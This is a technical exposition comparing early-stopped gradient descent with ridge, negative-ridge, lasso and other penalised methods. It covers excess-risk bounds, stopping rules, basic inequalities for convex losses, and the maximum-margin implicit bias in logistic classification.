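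For every such problem, every sample size and every λ ≥ 0, there is a stopping time at which gradient descent has an excess risk at most c times that of ridge regression. The constant c depends on b and on the tails of the inputs, but not on the number of parameters, the curvatures or the direction of the signal. The result holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−n/c₀) over the draw of the training inputs, where c₀ is another constant. The paper gives no numerical value for c, which may be larger than 1.69. One version of the theorem averages over w with uncorrelated components, which may have any sizes. The paper treats this averaging as a technical convenience.

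The proof rests on an effect that does not appear when the inputs are fixed. If there are many flat directions, each example has a sizeable component in them, nearly at right angles to the corresponding components of the other examples. A model can use these components to fit each outcome separately. The flat directions thereby act on the steep ones like an additional ridge penalty, even when λ = 0. The total penalty strength is

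μ = 1/t + (1/n) Σ_{i>k} sᵢ

where k is roughly the number of directions with curvature above μ. Up to constants, the excess risk of gradient descent is then at most

μ² Σ_{i≤k} wᵢ²/sᵢ + Σ_{i>k} sᵢwᵢ² + (σ²/n)(k + Σ_{i>k} sᵢ²/μ²)

The first two terms are the bias in the steep and flat directions, and the third is the variance. Tsigler and Bartlett showed earlier that the same expression, with λ in place of 1/t, is also a lower bound for ridge regression if the variance term is not too large.

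Wu and colleagues prove the bound for gradient descent by adapting the proof for ridge regression. In each eigendirection of the training data, with eigenvalue s, gradient flow acts like a ridge penalty of strength q(s), and s + q(s) always lies between (s + 1/t)/2 and s + 1/t. A similar bound holds for finite steps. They can therefore replace one method with the other at each stage of an upper bound, which changes the bound only by constant factors. The case in which ridge regression fits too much noise needs a separate argument. In that case, the excess risk of ridge regression is at least a constant times σ², and gradient descent can match that by stopping at time zero, where its excess risk is at most bσ².

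### Why ridge regression saturates

The guarantee does not hold in reverse. On some problems, the excess risk of tuned ridge regression exceeds that of stopped gradient descent by a factor that grows like a power of n. This happens when the signal lies mainly in steep directions.

To measure how much, Wu and colleagues consider problems whose curvatures fall at least as fast as i^(−a), for some a > 1, and whose signal satisfies

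Σ sᵢ^(1−2r) wᵢ² ≤ constant

A larger r requires the signal to be weaker in the flat directions. A target whose signal is weak in these directions is called smooth, because they often correspond to rapidly varying functions. No method can guarantee an excess risk that falls faster than n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) over the whole class.

Gradient descent achieves this rate for every r ≥ 0. At time t, it has fitted the directions with curvature above about 1/t, which number about t^(1/a), so the variance is of order t^(1/a)/n. The squared bias is at most of order t^(−2r), because the exponential filter leaves very little of the signal in steep directions unfitted. The two terms balance at t = n^(a/(1+2ar)), which gives the optimal rate.

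Ridge regression leaves a fraction λ/(s + λ) of the signal unfitted in every direction, however steep. Even if the whole signal lies in a direction with s = 1, the squared bias is of order λ², and a larger r cannot reduce it. The variance is of order λ^(−1/a)/n. The best choice is λ = n^(−a/(1+2a)), which gives an excess risk of order n^(−2a/(1+2a)). This is the optimal rate at r = 1, but it does not improve for smoother targets. This effect is called saturation, and it occurs because the qualification of ridge regression is only 1. Researchers had long inferred it from upper bounds, but Wu and colleagues credit its first formal proof to work from 2023.

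For a = 2 and r = 2, the excess risk falls as n^(−8/9) for gradient descent and n^(−4/5) for ridge regression. If we ignore constants, the excess risk of ridge regression at a million examples is about 3.4 times that of gradient descent, and ridge regression would need 4.6 million examples to match it. The best tuning also doesn't follow the rule λ = 1/t. Gradient descent should stop at about t = 22, where 1/t is 0.046, but the best ridge penalty is about 0.004. Ridge regression needs this weaker penalty to reduce its bias in the steep directions, but the weaker penalty also lets in more noise in the flat directions.

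### Comparison with stochastic gradient descent

Gradient descent uses the whole data set at every step. One-pass stochastic gradient descent uses each example once, in a step that depends only on the error for that example:

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − ηₖxₖ(xₖᵀθₖ₋₁ − yₖ)

In the version Wu and colleagues analyse, the step size halves after every n/log n examples. The initial step size has an upper limit, and the data run out after n steps, so the elapsed time is at most of order n/log n. This is too short if an important part of the signal lies in very flat directions. Gradient descent can train longer by reusing the data.

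For a = 2, the exponents of 1/n in the worst-case excess risk are as follows. The entries for the stochastic method omit logarithmic factors.

| Smoothness r | Gradient descent | Ridge regression | One-pass stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.800 | 0.889 |

The stochastic method does worse when r is below (a − 1)/(2a), which is 0.25 here. It does not saturate on smooth targets, because its remaining fraction in steep directions also falls exponentially.

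These are worst-case rates, and on individual problems the stochastic method can win. In an example that Wu and colleagues construct, one direction has curvature n^(−0.9) and contains the whole signal, with w₁ = n^0.45. At least n² − 1 other directions each have curvature 1/d, where d is the number of parameters. The flat directions have a combined variance of about 1, so they act like a ridge penalty of strength 1/n on the first direction. Gradient descent therefore always leaves a fraction of the signal of order

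(1/n)/n^(−0.9) = n^(−0.1)

The excess risk is this fraction squared, up to constants, so it is at least of order n^(−0.2) at every stopping time. Training to convergence does not help, because by then the flat directions fit part of the outcomes and no training error remains to correct. The same lower bound holds without noise.

One-pass stochastic gradient descent reaches an excess risk of order log(n)/n on this problem. It uses each example only once, so the model has not already fitted that example's outcome through the flat directions, and the error still contains information about the signal. The remaining error in the first direction falls exponentially, but the exponent grows only like n^0.1/log n. At a trillion examples it is about 0.6, and more than half of the squared error would still remain. With these exponents, the problem is therefore evidence about the theoretical limit, not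 about data sets that anyone uses.

Gradient descent regains its advantage if the curvatures fall quickly and without large gaps. The precise condition is that, for every threshold m below s₁, the curvatures below m sum to at most a constant times m times the number of curvatures above m. Exponential decay and sᵢ = i^(−a) with a > 1 both satisfy it. Wu and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the prediction error of suitably stopped gradient descent is within a constant factor of the stochastic method's for any signal.

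Stochastic gradient descent with several passes through the data includes both methods as special cases, since it approaches gradient flow as the steps shrink. With the right tuning, it is therefore at least as good as either. It is an open question whether its error can be far smaller than that of both on some problems.

### Descent with a negative shift

If the flat directions already shrink the signal too much, adding a positive penalty increases the prediction error, and the best ridge penalty may be negative. Wu and colleagues exclude negative penalties from their comparison, but they conjecture that gradient descent would still match ridge regression if it could take larger steps that overshoot.

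Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints*, combines a negative penalty with early stopping. The method, negative-shifted gradient descent, follows the gradient of the loss minus (ν/2)‖θ‖², for some ν > 0. In the limit of small steps,

dθ/dt = −∇f(θ) + νθ

and the fraction of the least-squares solution in a direction with curvature s is

s/(s − ν) · (1 − e^(−(s−ν)t))

As s approaches ν, the formula has the finite limit νt. Ridge regression with penalty −ν has only the first factor, s/(s − ν), which becomes infinite at s = ν. Ridge regression therefore requires ν to be smaller than every nonzero curvature in the training data, while training stopped at a finite time does not.

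The table compares the two methods for a data set with four curvatures. Ridge regression requires ν below 0.01, while the stopped run can use ν = 0.5 and t = 2.

| Curvature s | Fraction from ridge, ν = 0.005 | Fraction from shifted descent, ν = 0.5, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.001 | 1.142 |
| 1 | 1.005 | 1.264 |
| 0.1 | 1.053 | 0.306 |
| 0.01 | 2.000 | 0.034 |

Negative ridge regression amplifies the flattest direction most, and this is where noise adds the most error. Zhao proves that shifted descent can amplify only the steepest directions, those above a threshold that depends on the stopping time. With these settings the threshold is s = 0.5.

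The theory covers problems in which a few steep directions contain the signal and many flat directions contain none. In one case, the steep directions all have variance h, and the flat ones act like a ridge penalty of strength p. The curvature of the steep directions in the training data is then about h + p, and the minimum-norm solution recovers only a fraction h/(h + p) of the signal. With ν = h + p and t = 1/h, shifted descent multiplies this fraction by νt = (h + p)/h, which cancels the shrinkage.

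Suppose h and p stay fixed and the variance of each flat direction falls like n^(−ζ), with ζ between 0 and 1. The excess risk of shifted descent then falls at least as fast as n^(−ζ), while ridge regression with the best negative penalty has an excess risk of at least order n^(−ζ/2). The excess risk of ordinary gradient flow and of ridge regression with λ ≥ 0 stays above a positive constant, however well we tune them.

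In this case, multiplying the minimum-norm solution by a single number would have the same effect. Zhao therefore proves a second theorem for steep directions with different variances, where a single multiplier is not enough. In simulations of that second case with 380 examples, the average error was 1.7 times that of shifted descent for the best rescaled minimum-norm solution, 1.9 times for the best negative ridge solution, and 6.1 times for the best method with ordinary shrinkage.

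Zhao also simulated a broader set of 16 settings, 14 of which broke at least one assumption of the theory. In 12 of the 16, the curvatures followed a power law with no gap between steep and flat directions. Shifted descent had the lowest test error every time.

Each setting had 100 training examples and 500 validation examples for choosing ν and the stopping time, a far larger share of the data for tuning than most applications allow.

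### Choosing when to stop

All of these comparisons assume a well-chosen stopping time, which in practice has to come from the data. Sometimes the best choice is not to stop at all. In a direction with true component wᵢ, the error is smallest when the fraction equals s/(s + σ²/(nwᵢ²)). If the loss already includes a ridge penalty λ, gradient flow covers the fraction

s/(s + λ) · (1 − e^(−(s+λ)t))

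which rises towards s/(s + λ). If λ is at least σ²/(nwᵢ²) in every direction, the converged solution already shrinks each component enough, and stopping early can only increase the estimation and in-sample risks. If λ is smaller than this value in every direction, some finite stopping time is better than convergence. Without a penalty, this is always the case as long as there is noise. In the example with two predictors, the values are 0.022 and 0.2, so early stopping is useless once λ reaches 0.2.

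Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, give a rule that needs no validation data. They study kernel regression, which fits a function from a chosen family by least squares. A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs, and the eigenvalues ŝᵢ of the matrix of similarities between training inputs, divided by n, play the part of the curvatures. After rearrangement, their rule is to continue as long as

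(σ²/n) Σ min(tŝᵢ, 1) ≤ 1/(4e²t)

The left-hand side approximates the variance, since min(tŝᵢ, 1) is close to the fraction that gradient descent has fitted in each direction. The right-hand side is proportional to an upper bound on the squared bias. This bound holds for any target of norm at most 1, because s·e^(−2st) never exceeds 1/(2et). The rule therefore stops training roughly when the variance reaches the bound on the squared bias.

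If the i-th eigenvalue of the kernel falls like i^(−a), the excess risk at the chosen time is of order n^(−a/(1+a)), which is the best possible rate for targets of bounded norm. Raskutti and colleagues also show that kernel ridge regression has the same kind of guarantee when λ is chosen by the same criterion, with 1/λ in place of t. Early stopping takes less computation to tune, since each step takes about n² operations and each new λ about n³.

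The rule uses the outcomes only to estimate σ², so its stopping time does not adapt to targets that are smoother than the bound assumes. With a = 2, it always stops at a time of order n^(2/3). For a target with r = 2, the best time is of order n^(2/9). Stopping later, as the rule does, raises the excess risk from order n^(−8/9) to order n^(−2/3).

In simulations with a piecewise linear target and 10 to 300 examples, Raskutti and colleagues compared their rule with two others. One trained on half of the data and stopped when the error on the other half first rose. The other used Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which adds a correction for overfitting to the training error:

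(1/n)‖y − ŷ‖² + 2σ²D/n − σ²

Here ŷ is the vector of fitted values and D is the sum of the fractions over all directions. With more than 50 examples, the paper's own rule had the lowest average error of the three. But the target belonged to the family that this rule assumes, and according to the paper, the other two rules may be more robust when that assumption is wrong.

Zhao proves that, for normal inputs and noise, choosing among finitely many candidates by their error on held-out validation data gives a prediction error close to that of the best candidate. With 1,000 possible stopping times and 10,000 validation examples, the error is within about 14% of the best with probability 95%. With 1,000 validation examples, the bound at the same probability is 59%. Prediction error includes the noise in new outcomes, which no method can predict, so the relative loss in excess risk can be larger.

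Cross-validation avoids setting data aside permanently. In its leave-one-out form, it trains n times, each time without one example, and measures the error on the missing example. For ridge regression, a formula gives all of these errors from a single fit. Generalised cross-validation simplifies that formula further, and estimates the prediction error as

(1/n)‖y − ŷ‖² / (1 − D/n)²

This estimate can fail for stopped gradient descent, as an exactly solvable case shows. Suppose there are as many parameters as examples, the inputs are independent with variance 1, and the outcomes are pure noise with variance 1. As n grows, the prediction error and its estimate approach the following values.

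| Method | True prediction error | Generalised cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 1.171 | 1.171 |
| Gradient flow, t = 1 | 1.257 | 1.406 |

For ridge regression the estimate is correct. For gradient flow, it gives 0.406 for the amount by which the error exceeds the noise level, but the true value is 0.257. The formula relies on the penalty staying the same when an example is left out, whereas the exact penalty for early stopping, Q_t, depends on the inputs and so changes with each omission. Retraining without each example in turn avoids this problem, because the average error on the omitted examples has the same expected value as the prediction error of a model trained on n − 1 examples. However, this requires n training runs instead of one.

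## From least squares to any smooth convex loss

The exact formulas for least squares depend on its constant curvature, which lets the problem split into independent eigendirections. In most other models, the curvature changes as the parameters move. Logistic regression, for example, models the probability of a yes as 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u = xᵀθ. The curvature of its loss in u is 0.25 at u = 0 but about 0.007 at u = 5. The eigendirections can then turn during training, and no fixed filter describes the result. Early stopping still resembles a penalty, but the argument has to use inequalities, which give ranges instead of exact matches.

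### An inequality for every comparison point

The argument requires the loss f to be convex and smooth. A convex loss never falls below any of its tangent planes, so f(z) ≥ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)ᵀ(z − θ) for all θ and z. A loss is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For least squares, L is the largest curvature. The step size η must be at most 1/L.

Now choose any point z and follow the distance from the iterates to z. Paik and colleagues do this in three steps, beginning with the change in squared distance over one iteration:

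‖θₖ − z‖² − ‖θₖ₊₁ − z‖² = 2η∇f(θₖ)ᵀ(θₖ − z) − η²‖∇f(θₖ)‖²

Next, convexity implies that ∇f(θₖ)ᵀ(θₖ − z) is at least f(θₖ) − f(z), and smoothness implies that the iteration lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇f(θₖ)‖². Together these give

‖θₖ − z‖² − ‖θₖ₊₁ − z‖² ≥ 2η(f(θₖ₊₁) − f(z))

The loss never rises, so we can replace f(θₖ₊₁) by the final loss f(θ_T). The last step adds up these inequalities over all T iterations. The intermediate distances cancel, and with t = ηT the result is

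f(θ_T) − f(z) ≤ (‖θ₀ − z‖² − ‖θ_T − z‖²)/(2t)

Paik and colleagues call this a basic inequality. It also holds when the step size varies, with t as the sum of the step sizes, and a version for mirror descent replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence. If z is a minimiser and we drop the last term, the inequality becomes the standard textbook result that the loss is within ‖θ₀ − z‖²/(2t) of its minimum.

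If we keep z free and retain the last term, the inequality also bounds the size of the parameters. Suppose that training starts at zero and that z has the same training loss as θ_T. The left-hand side is then zero, so ‖θ_T − z‖ ≤ ‖z‖ and ‖θ_T‖ ≤ 2‖z‖. The norm of θ_T is therefore at most twice the smallest norm that achieves the same training loss. Wu and colleagues use this kind of comparison for logistic regression to show that stopped gradient descent combines a small training loss with a fairly small norm. The smallest-norm parameters with a given training loss also solve the penalised problem for some λ, so this bound already links the training path to the regularisation path.

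### The penalised loss of a stopped run

Let θ_λ be the penalised solution at λ = 1/t. Its penalised loss is no greater than that of any other point z, which we can rearrange as

f(θ_λ) − f(z) ≤ (‖θ₀ − z‖² − ‖θ_λ − θ₀‖²)/(2t)

Statisticians often start from this inequality to bound the error of a penalised method. It differs from the gradient descent inequality only in its last term, which contains the distance to θ₀ instead of to z.

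The resemblance is even closer than this suggests. The penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the penalised loss at z exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)‖θ_λ − z‖². Including this gives

f(θ_λ) − f(z) ≤ (‖θ₀ − z‖² − ‖θ_λ − z‖² − ‖θ_λ − θ₀‖²)/(2t)

The penalised solution therefore satisfies the basic inequality as well, for every z, with ‖θ_λ − θ₀‖²/(2t) to spare.

To compare penalised losses, Paik and colleagues remove the distance between θ_T and z. For any three points,

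‖θ₀ − z‖² − ‖θ_T − z‖² ≤ 2‖z − θ₀‖² − ½‖θ_T − θ₀‖²

and substituting this into the basic inequality gives

f(θ_T) + (1/4t)‖θ_T − θ₀‖² ≤ f(z) + (1/t)‖z − θ₀‖²

The left-hand side is the penalised loss of the stopped iterate at λ = 1/(2t), and the right-hand side is the penalised loss of z at λ = 2/t. Since z is arbitrary, we can choose the z that minimises the right-hand side. The left-hand side is therefore at most the optimal penalised loss at λ = 2/t, and by definition it is at least the optimal penalised loss at λ = 1/(2t). Paik and colleagues call this pair of bounds an envelope.

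The table shows the envelope for gradient flow from zero on the one-parameter loss f(θ) = ½(θ − 1)².

| Elapsed time t | Optimum at λ = 1/(2t) | Stopped run at λ = 1/(2t) | Optimum at λ = 2/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.417 | 0.432 | 0.476 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.0238 | 0.0250 | 0.0833 |

The stopped run stays near the lower limit, but similar penalised losses are weak evidence of similar parameters, because the penalised loss is nearly flat around its minimum. At t = 1, the stopped parameter is 0.632 and the penalised one is 0.667, a 5% difference that raises the penalised loss by only 0.5%. In general, the envelope alone guarantees only that the stopped iterate is at most √3 times as far from the penalised solution at λ = 1/(2t) as the starting point θ₀ is, a bound that θ₀ itself satisfies.

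### The distance between the two solutions

Wu and colleagues get a better bound by using the penalised solution itself as the comparison point. Suppose again that training starts at zero, and set λ = 1/t. The gradient of the penalised loss is zero at θ_λ, so ∇f(θ_λ) = −θ_λ/t. The basic inequality with z = θ_λ, followed by convexity, gives

½‖θ_T − θ_λ‖² − ½‖θ_λ‖² ≤ t(f(θ_λ) − f(θ_T)) ≤ −θ_λᵀ(θ_λ − θ_T)

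Expanding the squares and collecting terms leaves

‖θ_T − θ_λ‖² ≤ ½‖θ_T‖²

The penalised solution θ_λ lies in a ball around θ_T whose radius is ‖θ_T‖/√2, about 71% of the distance from zero to θ_T. The angle between θ_λ and θ_T is therefore at most 45 degrees, and ‖θ_T‖ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times ‖θ_λ‖. These bounds hold at every stopping time and for any number of parameters. They also hold when the loss has no minimiser, as in classification problems where the weights grow without limit.

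The limits are very loose for least squares. Gradient flow keeps between 1 and 1.30 times as much of each component as ridge regression at λ = 1/t, so the ratio of the solutions' lengths is in the same range. The angle between the solutions is at most about 7.5 degrees, and the distance between them is at most 23% of ‖θ_T‖. The example with two correlated predictors comes close to the 23% maximum at t = 1, but its angle is only half a degree.

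Other convex losses allow larger differences. With one parameter, gradient flow at time t is always between one and two times as far from zero as the penalised solution. To see why, suppose the penalised solution is at u > 0, where the slope of the loss has size u/t. The loss is at least this steep between 0 and u, so gradient flow reaches u by time t. Beyond u, the slope is at most u/t, so gradient flow moves at most another u in the remaining time. The ratio is nearly two for a loss that falls with slope 1 up to θ = 1 and slope 0.01 afterwards. At t = 100, gradient flow is at 1.99 and the penalised solution is at 1.

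With more parameters, the paths can also end at different points. Wu and colleagues argue that their bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, and refer to an example by Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar (2018), in *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths*. The loss is

f(x, y) = (x + 1)²/(y + 100)

for y > −100, and every point with x = −1 minimises it. From the starting point (2, 1), the penalised path ends at the nearest minimiser, (−1, 1). Gradient flow drifts upwards on the way and ends at about (−1, 1.022). The gap never closes, but it is less than 1% of the distance from the start, and the two directions differ by only 0.4 degrees.

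With the same loss, the angle between the two displacements is much larger when the starting point is near the edge of the domain. From (2, −99.9), the penalised path ends at (−1, −99.9) and gradient flow ends at about (−1, −97.9), so the angle is 34 degrees. It approaches 35.3 degrees as the starting point moves closer to the edge. The bound of 45 degrees is therefore fairly close to angles that can occur, although it is far above the angle for least squares.

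### Losses with a minimum curvature

A loss is strongly convex if its curvature is at least some m > 0 everywhere and in every direction. Such a loss has a single minimiser, where both paths end, so the distance between them must eventually shrink to zero. The general bound cannot show this because it stays at 71% of the length of the stopped solution.

Suggala and colleagues prove a bound that does shrink. Let M be the largest curvature and let c = 2m/(m + M). They match gradient flow at time t with the penalty strength

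λ = cm/(e^(cMt) − 1)

and show that the distance between the two solutions is then at most

(‖∇f(θ₀)‖/m) · [e^(−mt) − c/(e^(cMt) − 1 + c)]

If m = M, the bracket is zero at every t and the paths coincide, as they do for least squares with equal curvatures. The bound is small when m and M are close. For m = 0.9, M = 1.1 and t = 1, the distance is at most 0.066 times the length of the initial gradient, whereas the general bound can be as large as 0.47 times that length.

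However, the bound loosens quickly as the curvatures spread out. In the example with two correlated predictors, m = 0.1 and M = 1.9. At t = 1 the bound is about 23, which is 13 times the length of the stopped solution. The main problem is the rule for matching λ to t. Early in training it sets λ close to m/(Mt), far below 1/t when m is much smaller than M. In this example it pairs t = 1 with λ = 0.048. A sharper proof could not tighten the bound under this rule, because the bound is exact for a least-squares loss whose initial gradient lies entirely in the flattest direction. Suggala and colleagues expect a better choice of λ to improve the result.

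A much simpler argument also gives a bound that shrinks. Each solution approaches the minimiser at a known rate, so we can add the two distances, which changes the minus sign in the bracket to a plus. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths* (2018) objected that both bounds fall like e^(−mt) unless m = M, so the new one had no essential advantage. This is right about the late stages of training, but earlier the new bound can be much smaller. With m = 0.9 and M = 1.1, the simple bound at t = 1 is 0.84 times the length of the initial gradient, nearly 13 times the new one.

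Strong convexity also rules out many useful models. The loss of a linear model with more parameters than examples is flat in some directions, and the curvature of the logistic loss tends to zero as predictions become more confident.

### One penalty for a whole training path

A training path that is not close to the ridge path could still be the path of another penalty. In *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses*, Qian and Qian (2019) ask when a single convex penalty ψ can reproduce a whole path by varying only its strength λ. The exact penalty for least squares does not qualify, because its shape changes with the matrix Q_t as t grows.

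The condition uses the plane through each point of the path, perpendicular to the gradient there. All earlier points with a higher loss must lie on the uphill side of this plane. The uphill sides of all the planes must also share a region, where ψ can have its minimum. Every path of penalised solutions satisfies this condition.

Qian and Qian also prove a converse for any finite set of points. They build a nested series of convex sets, each touching one of the planes at the corresponding point of the path, and construct a penalty that is constant on the boundary of each set. For a continuous path, their penalised solutions can get as close to the path as desired but may not match it exactly.

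Gradient flow on a least-squares loss satisfies the condition. Each component of the gradient shrinks over time without changing sign, so the gradients at any two times point in broadly the same direction, and earlier points are always uphill from later ones. So for any finite list of stopping times, a single convex penalty gives all of the stopped solutions.

Other convex losses can violate the condition if the path turns far enough. Suppose the loss is the largest of three linear functions, with the corners rounded off. A run can head east down a slope of 1, turn left by 60 degrees onto a slope of 0.4, then turn left by another 60 degrees onto a slope of 0.16, so that it is heading partly back west. If the first stretch was long enough, the third linear function is lower at the starting point than at the run's current position, and no convex penalty can reproduce the run.

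Even where a penalty exists, its shape depends on the loss and the path, so we have to know the path before we can construct the penalty. Squared distance is a much more informative penalty because it is the same for every data set.

### Prediction error in generalised linear models

Paik and colleagues use the basic inequality to bound prediction error in generalised linear models. In these models, the loss for one example is A(u) − yu, where u = xᵀθ and A is a convex function. Linear regression uses A(u) = u²/2, logistic regression uses A(u) = log(1 + e^u), and Poisson regression, which models counts, uses A(u) = e^u.

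Let ε contain the differences between the observed outcomes and their expected values. The risk of θ is its expected loss on fresh outcomes at the same inputs, and it equals f(θ) + εᵀXθ/n. If training starts at zero, the basic inequality becomes

Risk(θ_T) − Risk(z) ≤ εᵀX(θ_T − z)/n + (‖z‖² − ‖θ_T − z‖²)/(2t)

The noise term can be large only if θ_T is far from z, but the last term then lowers the right-hand side. Wherever θ_T lies, the right-hand side is at most

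(t/2)‖Xᵀε/n‖² + ‖z‖²/(2t)

As t grows, the noise contributes more and the size of z matters less, much as variance and bias behave in least squares.

Suppose that z can be any vector of length at most b, that the d inputs are roughly uncorrelated with similar variance, and that the noise is independent across examples, with light tails and a scale of at most σ. At the stopping time that balances the two terms, the excess risk is then of order bσ√(d/n) with high probability. In Poisson regression, the curvature grows exponentially with u, so after each step the algorithm must also move the parameters back to the nearest point of length at most b.

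The same method gives a bound for ridge regression that is exactly twice the bound for early stopping, and the best λ is 1 divided by the best stopping time. The factor of two arises because the proof for ridge regression omits the term ‖θ_λ − z‖², which comes from the curvature of the penalty. Including this term removes the factor, so it is not a real advantage of early stopping.

The bounds hold however the expected outcomes depend on the inputs, so the model need not be correct. Because they are this general, they give only a weak guarantee for small data sets. For logistic regression with 200 examples, 20 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, and b = 1, the suggested stopping time is about 4.4, and the excess risk is then at most 0.23 with probability 95%. By comparison, if the logistic model is correct and its true parameters have length at most 1, an untrained model that gives every outcome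 a probability of one half has an excess risk of at most 0.125. With 20,000 examples, the bound for the stopped run falls to 0.023 and becomes useful.

Faster rates are possible under stronger assumptions. Wu and colleagues show that, for a correct logistic model with normal inputs of equal variance and true parameters of fixed length, the excess risk of suitably stopped gradient descent falls like d/n, up to logarithmic factors. They note that their proofs adapt easily to penalised solutions. All of these results are upper bounds, so two methods with the same bound can still differ in actual risk.

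### Experiments with three kinds of regression

To compare the methods directly, Paik and colleagues simulated linear, logistic and Poisson regression. For each model, they generated one data set with 200 examples and 20 parameters, and another with 100 examples and 200 parameters. The inputs were independent normal variables, and the true parameters were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 before scaling. They chose the signal and noise levels so that the prediction error would first fall and then rise along each path.

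In all six cases, the penalised training loss of gradient descent lay inside the envelope, as it must, and closely followed the lower limit. The prediction errors of the two methods formed similar curves. Of the two matching rules plotted, λ = 1/(2t) agreed better with gradient descent overall than λ = 2/t. The lowest errors along the two paths were also close, and neither method was consistently better. The individual coefficients followed similar paths too, although the paper has no theory comparing them.

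The plots leave out the usual rule λ = 1/t, so they cannot show which of the three rules is best. For least squares, a weaker penalty, λ = 0.53/t, minimises the largest gap between the two spectral filters. The simulations were also a fairly easy test of the match, because the inputs were independent. The nonzero curvatures of the least-squares loss therefore lie roughly between 0.5 and 1.7 in the smaller model and between 0.2 and 5.8 in the larger one. Strongly correlated inputs would spread the curvatures much further and provide a harder test.

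### Stopping a lasso computation early

The same inequality applies when the loss already includes a penalty with corners. An example is f(θ) = g(θ) + α‖θ‖₁, where g is smooth and convex and α is the strength of a lasso penalty. Proximal gradient descent takes a gradient step on g alone, then moves every coefficient towards zero by ηα, setting it to zero if it would cross zero. Proximal gradient descent is a common way to compute the lasso.

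Paik and colleagues prove that the basic inequality holds for this method without any change, with f as the whole loss, including the lasso penalty. The envelope follows in the same way. A stopped run that starts at zero therefore behaves like an approximate minimiser of

g(θ) + α‖θ‖₁ + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

with λ again of order 1/t. This combination of a lasso and a ridge penalty is known as the elastic net. The bound of 45 degrees carries over too, because its proof uses only the basic inequality and convexity.

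With a single coefficient and squared-error loss, the earlier one-parameter formulas apply again, with the lasso solution in place of the best fit.

The ridge term has a visible effect when predictors are strongly correlated. If two predictors are identical, the lasso does not determine how to divide a coefficient between them, since every split with matching signs has the same loss and penalty. The elastic net divides it equally. Proximal gradient descent from zero also divides it equally at every step, because it applies the same update to both coefficients.

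## Classification when the weights would grow without limit

In classification, the logistic loss often keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimise it. If training never stops, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges. Penalised solutions behave the same way as λ falls to zero. The direction of the weights determines which labels the model predicts, and their length determines how confident its probabilities are, so direction and length need separate comparisons.

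### A loss without a minimum

Write the two classes as yᵢ = 1 and yᵢ = −1. The logistic loss is then

f(θ) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢxᵢᵀθ))

and the model predicts class 1 wherever xᵀθ is positive. The training data are separable if some θ classifies every example correctly, so that yᵢxᵢᵀθ > 0 for all i. If there are at least as many parameters as examples, such a θ almost always exists, even when the labels are pure noise.

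Doubling this θ doubles every yᵢxᵢᵀθ and lowers the loss. Scaling θ up further brings the loss as close to zero as we like, but every term of the sum stays positive, so the loss is above zero at every finite θ. Gradient descent with small steps drives the loss towards zero, so the weights grow without limit.

The simplest case has one parameter and one example, with f(θ) = log(1 + e^(−θ)). Gradient flow follows dθ/dt = 1/(1 + e^θ), and integrating from θ = 0 gives

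θ + e^θ = t + 1

The penalised solution at λ = 1/t satisfies θ(1 + e^θ) = t instead.

| Elapsed time t | Gradient flow | Penalised, λ = 1/t | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 3.36 | 1.21 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 7.23 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 11.38 | 2.43 |

Both solutions grow roughly like log t, but the penalised one is smaller by about log log t. Their ratio therefore tends to one, while their difference grows without limit, though extremely slowly. Matching them exactly requires a weaker penalty, close to 1/(t log t) for large t. At t = 100, this penalty is about 0.0022 instead of 0.01.

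### The maximum margin

With several parameters, many directions can separate the same data. For a unit vector u, yᵢxᵢᵀu is the distance of example i from the decision boundary, negative if the example is on the wrong side. The margin of u is the smallest of these distances. Suppose there are positive examples at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and negative ones at (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). The direction (1, 0) separates them with a margin of 0.5, but (1, 1)/√2 has a margin of 1.41, the largest possible.

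In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin direction. This happens because the gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, and when θ is large, the influence of example i is close to exp(−yᵢxᵢᵀθ). If two examples lie at distances 1 and 1.5 from the boundary, the nearer one has about 150 times as much influence as the other when θ has length 10, and about 22,000 times as much when θ has length 20. In the limit, only the nearest examples, called support vectors, affect the direction.

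If the direction settles on some u, then u must be a sum Σ aᵢyᵢxᵢ over support vectors, with aᵢ ≥ 0. Let γ be the margin of u, and let u′ be any other direction, with margin γ′. Then

1 = uᵀu = γ Σ aᵢ and uᵀu′ = Σ aᵢyᵢxᵢᵀu′ ≥ γ′ Σ aᵢ

Dividing the second by the first gives γ′/γ ≤ uᵀu′ ≤ 1, so no other direction has a larger margin.

This argument assumes that the direction settles. The full proof by Soudry and colleagues shows that it does, for any separable data set, any starting point, and any smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, provided the steps are small enough. The weights after time t are

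θ(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢxᵢᵀŵ ≥ 1 for every example. It points in the maximum-margin direction and has length 1/γ, where γ is now the maximum margin. The remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows at most like log log t. In least squares, by contrast, the starting point can affect where the run ends.

The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t, so halving that error requires roughly squaring the training time. A run that stops early may therefore be far from the maximum-margin direction. At θ = 0 every example has the same influence, so gradient descent first moves along the average of the yᵢxᵢ. Penalised solutions with a large λ lie in nearly the same direction as this average.

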